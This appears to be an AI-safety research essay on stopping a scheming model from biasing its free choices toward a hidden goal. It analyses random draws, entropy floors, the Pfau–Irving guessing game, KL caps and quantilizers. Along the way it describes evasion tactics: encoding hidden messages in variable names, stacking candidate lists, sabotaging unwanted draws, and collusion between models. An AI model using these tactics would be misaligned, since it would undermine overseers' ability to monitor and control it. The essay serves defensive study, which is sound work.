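An outside auditor may see the probability of each sampled answer but be unable to query the probabilities of other answers. *Estimating the Effective Support Size in Constant Query Complexity* (2022) distinguishes this weaker form of access from one that allows such queries. The weaker form would be enough for the test with five samples, since it uses only the probabilities of the sampled answers.

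A language model, however, assigns these probabilities to individual texts rather than to classes. In the earlier example, each library has 2⁶⁰ differently worded programs. A model that always uses D and varies its names evenly gives each program a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, while a model that chooses evenly among all four libraries gives each one 2⁻⁶². An overseer who knew the number of wordings could tell the models apart from the probability of a single sample. In practice nobody knows that number, so a tiny probability could mean that the model rarely chooses the library or that it rarely uses the wording.

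The overseer could make the model name its library before writing the program. If each library has a one-token name, a single calculation then gives the probability of each of the four. With longer names, the overseer multiplies the probabilities of each name's tokens. The overseer also has to check that the program uses the library the model named, because models' stated preferences only weakly predict which libraries they use.

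This calculation is harder if the model reasons before it chooses. The probabilities after the reasoning depend on that particular reasoning, and may be close to 0 or 1. The overseer would have to sample many pieces of reasoning, read the four probabilities after each, and average them. If every piece ends in a firm decision, averaging is no better than counting choices.

### Drawing from the model's list

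The overseer could also move the random choice outside the model. The model lists the acceptable libraries, an external random source picks one, and the model writes the program with it. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of this arrangement as a defence against exploitable search, but some of its strengths and limits follow from elementary probability.

If a library is drawn evenly from a list of L different libraries, each has a probability of 1/L. Shannon entropy and min-entropy are then both log₂ L bits, and the overseer doesn't need any samples to confirm it. Fresh draws are also independent from one program to the next, so a model can't coordinate them through the date or a shared history. Existing NIST guidance on high-quality random bits treats a string as fully random if its entropy per bit is within 2⁻³² of 1, about one part in four billion.

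The overseer has to fix the list before the draw. If the model could predict the draw before writing the list, it would put D in the position that the draw was going to pick.

Even with a fair draw, the model still decides what goes on the list. Suppose 64 libraries would work and three of them serve the hidden objective. If the model lists those three and one other, the harm rate is 75 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent for an even choice among all 64. Requiring at least 32 entries would reduce the maximum harm rate to 9.4 per cent. This is the same bound as for a min-entropy floor, with the minimum list length L in place of 2ᵇ, so the overseer again has to know roughly how many acceptable choices exist. Otherwise, the model can justify a short list by claiming that nothing else works.

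The overseer also needs the partition to remove duplicates. Otherwise, the model could list A alongside three packages that all install D.

Other sources can add entries to the list. If an older, trusted model contributes eight harmless libraries and the suspect model contributes four harmful ones, the harm rate falls to a third. But a draw can't produce an option that nobody listed, so it wouldn't stop a deceptive research adviser from leaving out what the researchers have overlooked.

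A model can also undermine a random draw by deliberately writing faulty programs for some of the results. If it does this whenever the draw picks A, B or C, and the overseer keeps drawing until a program passes, every finished program uses D. Even if the overseer redraws only once, from the remaining three libraries, D has a 50 per cent chance overall. The overseer could have a different model write the program, or compare failure rates across libraries. If programs with D nearly always pass and programs with the others usually fail, the overseer has a reason to investigate.

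### Information left in the wording

Suppose all of this works, and the model's choice of library is perfectly even for every request. It can still send messages through its wording. Let Z be the hidden message, Y the full text of the program and C the library. Since the text determines the library, the chain rule for mutual information gives, for any request x,

I(Z; Y | x) = I(Z; C | x) + I(Z; Y | C, x).

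The first term on the right is the information that passes through the choice of library. A floor of b bits limits it to log₂ N − b, provided the floor also holds for someone who knows Z, and an even choice reduces it to zero. The second term is the information in the wording once the library is known. The floor on meanings doesn't limit this term, so the 60 bits in the variable names remain available. Over a thousand programs, they can encode 7,500 characters of plain text.

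Adding a floor on wording entropy doesn't close this channel, because encrypted messages also look random. The second term is zero only if the text is independent of the message Z, given the request and the library. The overseer can't guarantee this while the suspect model chooses the words, since anything the model knows could influence them.

The wording therefore has to come from a process that the overseer trusts and that sees only the request and the chosen class. This process can be a fixed template for each library, which reduces wording entropy to zero, or a trusted model that writes the program, in which case the wording can vary freely. In both cases, by the data-processing inequality, the text carries no more information about Z than the class does. A floor on surface entropy would rule out the template, even though the template's wording adds no information about Z.

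Having a trusted model paraphrase the suspect model's program is less secure because the paraphraser reads the original text. Any feature that survives paraphrasing, such as the order of the functions, can still carry part of the message.

As an alternative, UK AISI suggests proving that a system makes no "use" of its free choices and picks arbitrarily among equally good options. Such a proof could cover the wording without anyone rewriting it, but UK AISI lists this as an open problem too.

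The less the class specifies, the more the trusted process has to do. If the suspect model supplies only the name of a library, it can pass on at most 2 bits, but the trusted model has to write the whole program. If it supplies a 500-bit specification, the trusted model has less to work out, but up to 500 bits can get through, minus whatever the overseer has randomized. Most of the value of a research plan may lie in its details, and if a trusted model could fill those in from a short description, the overseer would have little reason to consult the suspect model.

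## Requirements that need no fixed list of meanings

A floor on semantic entropy protects only the choices the overseer thought to include in the partition. Two proposals do not require a partition chosen in advance. In the first, from *Unexploitable search*, an opponent decides for each request which differences between answers matter. The second limits how far a model's output can depart from that of a trusted reference, such as an imitation of human programmers.

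### A guessing game

The game has two players, Alice and Bob, both AI models. Alice is the model whose choices should be random. Pfau and Irving credit David "Davidad" Dalrymple with the idea of controlling entropy through a game. Their version has four moves.

1. Bob sees the request and picks a classifier E, which labels every possible answer either "evil" or "not evil". He doesn't show it to Alice.
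2. Alice writes an answer Y.
3. If E doesn't label Y evil, Alice wins.
4. If E labels Y evil, Bob writes an answer Y′ of his own, knowing E. He wins only if Y′ scores about as well as Y on the visible reward and E doesn't label it evil.

Without the last move, Bob could win every game by labelling everything evil. The "evil" label needn't have anything to do with harm. For example, if Alice always builds on library D, Bob can label D evil, write an equally good program with library A and win every time.

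If Alice chooses evenly among the four libraries, labelling only D evil wins Bob a quarter of the games. He wins more often by labelling every library but one evil, because he needs only one permitted answer for himself. Alice then wins only if she uses the unlabelled library. Bob will leave the one she uses least unlabelled, so her chance of winning is the probability that she uses it. That chance is highest, at 25 per cent, when she chooses evenly.

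This makes the game stricter than a min-entropy floor in one respect. A model that splits its programs evenly among B, C and D has 1.58 bits of min-entropy but loses every game, because Bob permits only A. To win 20 per cent of games against the best possible Bob, Alice must use every library at least 20 per cent of the time, which leaves at most 40 per cent for D.

### Equilibrium with unlimited computation

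Pfau and Irving analyse the case in which reward is either 0 or 1 and both players have unlimited computation. In the only equilibrium, Bob picks one acceptable text at random and labels every other text evil, while Alice chooses evenly among all N acceptable texts. Their proof is that if Bob permitted some texts more often than others, Alice could always answer with the one he permits most and win more than 1/N of the games.

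To draw any conclusion about harm, they need to assume that near every bad output there is a good output with similar visible reward, which they call the symmetric-solutions assumption. This would hold if every bad program were a good program with a few subtle flaws that somebody could remove without affecting the score. They conclude that at least half of Alice's outputs are good at equilibrium, which meets the deliberately weak goal they set for a first analysis.

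The conclusion that at least half of the outputs are good needs the slightly stronger assumption that each bad output has a good neighbour of its own, because several bad outputs might otherwise share one. Suppose a program has ten places, each of which could contain one flaw or none. There are 1,024 versions of the program, and all 1,023 flawed ones can be repaired into the same sound version. An even choice among all the versions would almost always give a flawed one.

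Pfau and Irving acknowledge that this equilibrium is the same as the optimum of maximum-entropy training, so it has the same problems of counting texts. If one choice has 8 wordings and another has 2, Alice still splits them 80/20. The game would also be useless as training, because Alice would lose practically every time whether or not she varied her libraries. With 2⁶² acceptable programs and a Bob who permits only one of them, she wins about once in 4.6 quintillion games even if she plays perfectly.

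Any advantage must therefore come from restricting the players. Pfau and Irving suggest limiting Bob to classifiers that a small enough circuit can compute, or to classifiers defined by short prompts.

### Classifiers made from short prompts

A prompt can act as a classifier with the help of a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Let b(y | x) be the probability that the base model gives to answer y after request x, and let b(y | x, p) be the probability when Bob's prompt p is added. The classifier labels y evil if the prompt makes it less likely:

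b(y | x, p) < b(y | x).

If Bob's prompt is "Use library A", programs built on A become more likely and the others less likely, so the label applies to every library except A. The players don't have to discuss anything, which avoids the practical difficulty of training models over several turns of dialogue.

The useful feature of this definition is that most wording cancels out. For a program y that makes choice c, the effect of the prompt splits into two factors:

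b(y | x, p) / b(y | x) = [b(c | x, p) / b(c | x)] × [b(y | c, x, p) / b(y | c, x)].

The first factor is the effect on the choice, and the second is the effect on the wording, given the choice. A prompt about libraries shouldn't change which variable names are likely, so the second factor is close to 1 and all wordings of a choice get the same label. Nobody has to supply a list of libraries, because the base model already treats programs that use A alike when given a prompt about A.

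Pfau and Irving add that no short prompt describes an arbitrary mapping from old variable names to new ones. A counting argument supports them. Specifying one of 8 names for each of 20 variables takes 60 bits. Only about a billion descriptions are shorter than 30 bits, so at most one naming scheme in a billion can have a description that short. Bob can't ask for a particular scheme in a short prompt unless the scheme has some regularity.

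They estimate that the game would converge exponentially faster than training on token entropy if the prompt length needed to describe every safety-relevant property grows only as the logarithm of the solution's length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a program of 1,000 tokens is one of about 2^16,600 strings, while a prompt of ten tokens is one of about 2^166. Bob still couldn't try all the prompts, so the speed-up also depends on how well he searches.

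### Regular names and secret constants

Some renamings have short descriptions, such as "put all variable names in capitals" or "name the variables in French". Wording therefore still matters somewhat in the game, and Bob can beat an Alice who never writes in French. This wastes some of her training, but it doesn't let her make up for a fixed library by varying her names. An entropy floor does allow that, because it applies to the total entropy of names and library choice. In the game, Bob attacks whichever property Alice varies least. If she never uses library A, he plays "Use library A" and wins, however many languages she uses for her names.

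Prompts unrelated to the task cause a different problem. "Think of the sea" shouldn't affect the choice of library, so the first factor is close to 1 and the prompt's tiny effects on the wording decide the label. The prompt then sorts programs by their names almost arbitrarily, like a hash, even though it doesn't describe a renaming. The claim that renamings drop out therefore needs an extra rule, such as counting a prompt only if it changes an answer's probability by some minimum factor.

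Hidden messages are harder to prevent. A model could encrypt 60 bits and spell them out in its variable names. No short prompt would pick out the resulting programs unless Bob knew the key, so the game gives Alice no reason to stop. Pfau and Irving explicitly set the information channel aside when they introduce the game.

The same difficulty can affect the secret reward. Encryption software often contains a long constant that looks random. Suppose most such constants are safe, but Alice knows a few that would let her break the encryption. Bob and the base model cannot tell the unsafe constants from the others, and no short prompt separates them, even though the choice determines whether Alice can break the encryption. An overseer could solve this by drawing the constant from an outside source, but would first have to recognize it as a choice worth controlling.

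Even a short description helps only if the base model can apply it. "Contains a mistake in how it checks the length of the input" is short, but a base model that can't detect the mistake will give the same label to programs with and without it.

### Could the game corrupt a harmless model?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a more basic objection in a comment on *Unexploitable search*. Suppose the set of classifiers is small and consists of good detectors of harm. If Alice is always harmless, Bob loses whenever he plays an honest detector, so he has an incentive to play the detector's negation, which labels harmless answers evil. He can then win by writing a harmful answer that scores just as well, and Alice can defend herself only by sometimes being harmful.

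With one detector and its negation, this is matching pennies. If Alice is harmful with probability a, Bob wins with probability a or 1 − a, whichever is larger. Alice does best by making a equal to 1 − a, so she is harmful half the time, even if she would never have done harm without the game. This result doesn't depend on how common harmful answers are. If they made up 1 per cent of the acceptable answers, choosing uniformly among them would lead to harm 1 per cent of the time, while the game would lead to harm 50 per cent of the time. Greenblatt sees no way to reduce the rate from a half to nearly zero and considers the proposal unworkable.

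Pfau replied that sampling in proportion to reward would rarely do harm, so a harmless Alice is already close to equilibrium. Greenblatt answered that this argument relies on the maximum-entropy optimum, which the restricted classifiers were supposed to replace. Pfau agreed that the restricted game is significantly different.

His second, stronger reply is that safety classifiers are a small minority of those that short prompts can define. If Alice is harmless, Bob looks for things she rarely does, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Bob also prefers classifiers that permit as little as possible, so he would have little use for a broad one that permits all harmful answers or all harmless ones.

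Whether this works depends on what the fine-grained classifiers distinguish. Suppose Bob's prompts can single out several non-overlapping kinds of answer that earn the same reward. Alice's chance of winning is the probability of her least likely kind, so at equilibrium she gives every kind equal probability.

| Kinds of answer that prompts can single out | Alice's chance of winning | Harmful answers |
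|---|---|---|
| 1 harmful, 1 harmless | 50% | 50% |
| 1 harmful, 99 harmless | 1% | 1% |
| 50 harmful, 50 harmless | 1% | 50% |

The first row is Greenblatt's case and the second is Pfau's. The third arises if there are 50 libraries and prompts can ask for each with or without a security flaw. Finer distinctions then don't reduce harm at all, because every harmless kind has a harmful counterpart. The symmetric-solutions assumption describes a similar case, in which each bad output is close to a good one. Greenblatt's objection therefore seems right for code with hidden flaws.

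Even if Alice is harmful half the time, she may be unable to carry out a plan. If the plan needs five programs that all use library D and contain the flaw, and Alice chooses independently among the 100 kinds each time, the chance that all five qualify is one in ten billion. Pfau's reply therefore separates the three aims described earlier, which set different conditions on the classifiers.

- To stop Alice from returning to the same few answers, it is enough that she satisfies almost every classifier with some small probability.
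- To stop her from serving one side objective again and again, she has to spread her answers over all the safety-related classifiers, not almost all of them. Some safety problem may turn up every time, provided that it keeps changing.
- To make harm rare altogether, there must be many more classifiers that permit no harmful answer of any kind. Pfau calls this a very strong assumption, doubts that it holds for backdoors in code, and concedes that this is essentially Greenblatt's point.

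Pfau thinks the first two aims may not be too hard to achieve, because a single answer can rarely satisfy many classifiers at once. For instance, if a researcher asks for improvements to a red-teaming algorithm, Bob's prompts might each require the answer to draw on a particular paper, and no short answer can draw on a hundred papers. He also expects an answer that served many harmful objectives to be visibly bad, so that the ordinary reward or an audit would block it. A hidden flaw can go into a program built on any library, so including one rules out fewer other choices than drawing on a particular paper does.

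If Bob shares Alice's hidden objective, he can avoid the prompts that would expose her, and both models would appear to play well. UK AISI suggests checking for this sort of collusion by freezing one player and training the other further. If the frozen player's reward hardly falls, it was probably not underperforming on purpose. Freezing Alice and training a fresh Bob would reveal a neglected library, unless the fresh Bob also avoids the relevant prompts.

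Pfau also said he would be convinced by the test, mentioned earlier, of whether the game can cure a model that has learned to write vulnerable code. Nobody seems to have published results from this test as of October 2026. It would be more informative if it included two other copies of the model. One would be trained with a token-entropy bonus, to see whether the game works better than the bonus. The other would never have learned to write vulnerabilities. If that copy wrote them more often during the game, Greenblatt's objection would hold in practice as well as in theory.

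### Capping the distance from a reference

In the same discussion, Pfau suspects that everything depends on how far a model can deviate from the optimum. He mentions keeping the model close to human imitation as a natural way to build in some view of which outputs are dangerous. KL divergence is the usual measure of closeness, and capping it has quite different effects from setting a minimum on entropy.

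Let P be the model's distribution over texts and Q the reference's. Each text y makes exactly one choice c, so P(y) = P(c) P(y | c), and likewise for Q. Substituting these into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(texts) = KL(choices) + Σ P(c) KL(P(· | c) ‖ Q(· | c)), summed over every choice c.

The last term is the average divergence in wording once the choice is fixed. It can't be negative. For any two distributions p and q, log₂ t ≤ (t − 1)/ln 2 implies that

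−KL(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p)/ln 2 ≤ 0.

Therefore KL(choices) ≤ KL(texts). This follows from the data-processing inequality, which says that sorting outputs into groups can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. The result holds for every grouping, so capping the KL divergence between texts at κ bits also caps it at κ bits for libraries, update settings and properties that no overseer has thought of.

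Surface entropy splits into a choice part and a wording part in the same way that divergence does. A model can meet a minimum on surface entropy through either part alone, but a maximum on divergence limits both parts. Varying its names can't make up for always choosing the same library, because the wording part of the divergence is never negative and so can't offset the part that comes from the choice of library.

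The date-extraction program shows the effect. Let the reference choose evenly among the four libraries and among 8 names for each of 20 variables.

| Policy | KL over libraries (bits) | KL over wording (bits) | KL over texts (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always D, names varied | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Even choice of library, one fixed set of names | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Always D, one fixed set of names | 2 | 60 | 62 |

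The second policy passes a floor at 95 per cent of maximum surface entropy but fails a cap of 0.1 bits on texts. That cap limits D to 42 per cent of programs, whatever the model does with its names. A cap of 1 bit raises the limit to 81 per cent, and a cap of 2 bits removes it. Although the third policy's choice of library is perfectly even, it fails any reasonable cap, as it failed the entropy floor.

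### Two bits out of thirty

A cap of 0.1 bits would leave a model almost no room to improve on its reference. If the reference produces an outcome with probability p, a model that always produces it must differ from the reference by at least log₂(1/p) bits. For a problem that the reference solves once in a thousand attempts, that is about 10 bits, even if the model changes nothing else. For a task with three independent problems of that kind, it is about 30 bits.

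An overseer might therefore allow 30 bits for a program of 1,000 tokens, which is only 0.03 bits per token. Always using library D uses 2 of those bits, so a model could fix fifteen separate four-way choices within the allowance. A KL cap limits how improbable a departure is, regardless of how much it matters, and always choosing the same one of four ordinary libraries uses few bits because each is already a common choice.

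The cap works better against harm that the reference would almost never produce. An appendix to *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, explains that KL divergence can prevent failures that take many bits of optimization and that a human would be extremely unlikely to produce. But exploitable search mostly consists of choices that a human might well have made. A commenter in the forum discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* has a similar intuition that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, preventing gibberish but doing little to restrain a model's long-term plans.

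Developers also tend to apply these limits too loosely for this purpose. *Lecture 10* of The RLHF Book, a textbook on training with human feedback, describes how the first work to apply that training to language models set a target for KL divergence. A controller raised the penalty when divergence was above the target and lowered it when below, by at most 2 per cent per update. A target like this applies to the average across requests. If 1 per cent of requests come from banks, a model that uses D for every bank and otherwise copies the reference adds only 0.02 bits to that average, so the cap, like an entropy floor, has to hold for each request.

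Other methods limit each update instead. One example in *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* is Trust Region Policy Optimization, which keeps the new policy close to the current one. Many small updates can still move a model far from where it started, so such limits don't replace a fixed reference.

A competing incentive can also outweigh a penalty. *POPE* (2026), a paper on training models to solve hard reasoning problems, reports an experiment that trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. Next-token entropy rose sharply early in training and stayed high, but the model solved few additional problems. Although the experiment did not involve hidden objectives, it suggests that adding a KL penalty to a token-entropy bonus doesn't reliably make the extra entropy useful.

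One remedy is to measure divergence at several levels. Johnston, commenting on outputs that are strange despite a low KL divergence, wonders whether a penalty could apply both token by token and to a high-level summary of the text. By the data-processing inequality, divergence over summaries is never larger than divergence over texts, so a limit on summaries would add a constraint only if it were tighter than the limit on texts. For example, an overseer could allow 30 bits for the text and 0.1 bits for a summary that names the library. But this brings back the partition, because only the 30-bit cap would apply to details the summary leaves out, such as update settings.

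### Human imitation as the reference

In his comments on *Unexploitable search*, Greenblatt says he prefers to address exploitable search with a KL penalty relative to humans. A human continues a model's output from any point part way through, as effectively and safely as they can. A second model is trained to imitate these continuations, and the first is penalized for departing from the imitator. He expects this to discourage actions that look highly anomalous to humans, which are probably more likely to be exploitative. He would also combine the penalty with other measures that correlate with harmless output and leave fewer acceptable answers.

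Pfau welcomed a KL penalty but replied that it is measured over actions, which are tokens, and so has the same problems as a token-entropy bonus. Greenblatt disagreed, saying the penalty has those problems no more than the game does. Pfau then realized he had assumed a different proposal and turned to other objections.

Greenblatt is right on the narrow point, because a cap on divergence avoids both of Pfau and Irving's complaints about token entropy. The first was that a model can raise token entropy through variable names, and the inequality above rules out the equivalent trick for a cap. The second was that the guarantee holds only at an optimum that nobody can reach. A cap applies to whatever model training produces, and an overseer can estimate the divergence by sampling texts and averaging log₂(P/Q). If the model reasons before it answers, the divergence over reasoning and answer together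 is an upper limit on the divergence over answers. Pfau's suspicion still applies in a weaker form, because bits of wording and bits of choice count toward the same cap.

He also objects that humans would have to write continuations throughout training, and that a reference that imitates them gives little guidance once a model is more capable than they are. He wants a method for AI systems that do research at that level and doesn't want to assume a supply of sufficiently capable people. He says Greenblatt's method might persuade him if he had cheap access to such people. He would then ask how many human examples it needs and how long it takes to reform a model that starts out malign. In his example, the first solution the model finds imports an insecure package in its opening lines, so every human continuation would start from a program that already depends on the package.

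Game-playing programs offer some evidence on the human ceiling. *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* reports that in chess and Go, search with a KL penalty towards a human-imitating policy played better than that policy alone and predicted strong human players' moves more accurately. So a model can improve on its reference while staying fairly close to it, at least where the rules determine the winner.

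Greenblatt doesn't much like using a base model as the reference, because the base model might itself be scheming or be much less capable than humans. A reference model's ordinary habits are also enough to cause problems. All eight models in the experiment by Twist and colleagues used SQLAlchemy for nearly every database program. If any of them were the reference, a model that always used SQLAlchemy would incur almost no penalty.

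Humans have habits too, so suppose that every programmer uses one favourite library for everything, and that each of four libraries is the favourite of a quarter of programmers. A reference that faithfully imitates a randomly chosen programmer would use D for all five programs of a plan a quarter of the time. A model that always uses D diverges from this reference by 2 bits in total, compared with 10 if the reference chose independently for each program. An overseer who wants independent choices would have to restart the reference for each program, with no memory of the earlier ones.

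An imitator's uncertainty about people creates a further gap. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced systems trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction, and they rebut six arguments to the contrary. Their claim does not cover a model that is trained for reward and only kept close to an imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that an imitator that learns by Bayesian updating can't rule out unlikely behaviour in situations it is unsure about, and that a reward-seeking model can exploit whatever probability remains.

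A model can behave strangely while staying close to the imitator. Suppose the imitator gives a 1-in-1,000 chance to the hypothesis that it is imitating somebody with a certain strange habit. It then gives every text at least a thousandth of the probability that person would give it. A model that behaves exactly like that person is therefore at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits away from the imitator, however long the output is. Cohen and colleagues propose a theoretical alternative in which the imitator asks for help when it is uncertain, so that the model avoids anything the human *might not* do.

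### Limiting the ratio instead of the average

KL divergence is an average, so a cap on it has the same weakness as a Shannon floor. Suppose a trusted reference causes some disaster with a probability of one in a trillion. A model that always causes the disaster has a divergence of about 40 bits from the reference, which exceeds a 30-bit cap. But a model that causes it 77 per cent of the time can stay within the cap, because its harmless outputs add almost nothing to the divergence and so bring the average down.

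Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a method with a firmer guarantee. A quantilizer ranks the reference's possible outputs by how well they score and then samples from the top fraction q, keeping the proportions that they have in the reference. If q is 0.1, it picks at random from the best tenth. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference, so for any cost that is never negative,

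average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the reference.

The overseer doesn't need to know what the cost is. It could be harm of a kind nobody has described, or the hidden objective S itself. Taylor also proved that, among all methods that limit unknown costs to this extent, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected score. If q is 2⁻³⁰ (a ratio of 30 bits), the one-in-a-trillion disaster can happen at most 0.1 per cent of the time.

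When the reference distribution is uniform over N choices, of which m are harmful, the bound becomes (1/q) × m/N. A min-entropy floor gives the same bound if the permitted shortfall is log₂(1/q) bits. The quantilizer achieves it without a partition, because limiting the ratio for every text also limits it for every group of texts.

If all four libraries score equally, the requirement leaves open which tied programs belong to the top fraction q. If the suspect model breaks the ties, every program could use D when q is a quarter. When q is a half, D can appear at most half the time, so the plan that needs D in five independent programs succeeds at most 3.1 per cent of the time. If the overseer breaks the ties at random, D appears 25 per cent of the time for any q.

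An overseer could approximate this by drawing 100 programs from a trusted model, scoring them with the visible reward and choosing at random among the best ten. The suspect model then has no influence on the choice, but it also contributes nothing to the work. If it writes or ranks the candidates, the guarantee depends on checking that no text has become more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference. As with a KL cap, gaining capability weakens the guarantee. Getting a result that the reference produces once in a million attempts requires a q of about one in a million, and the bound then limits harm only if the reference does harm less often than that.
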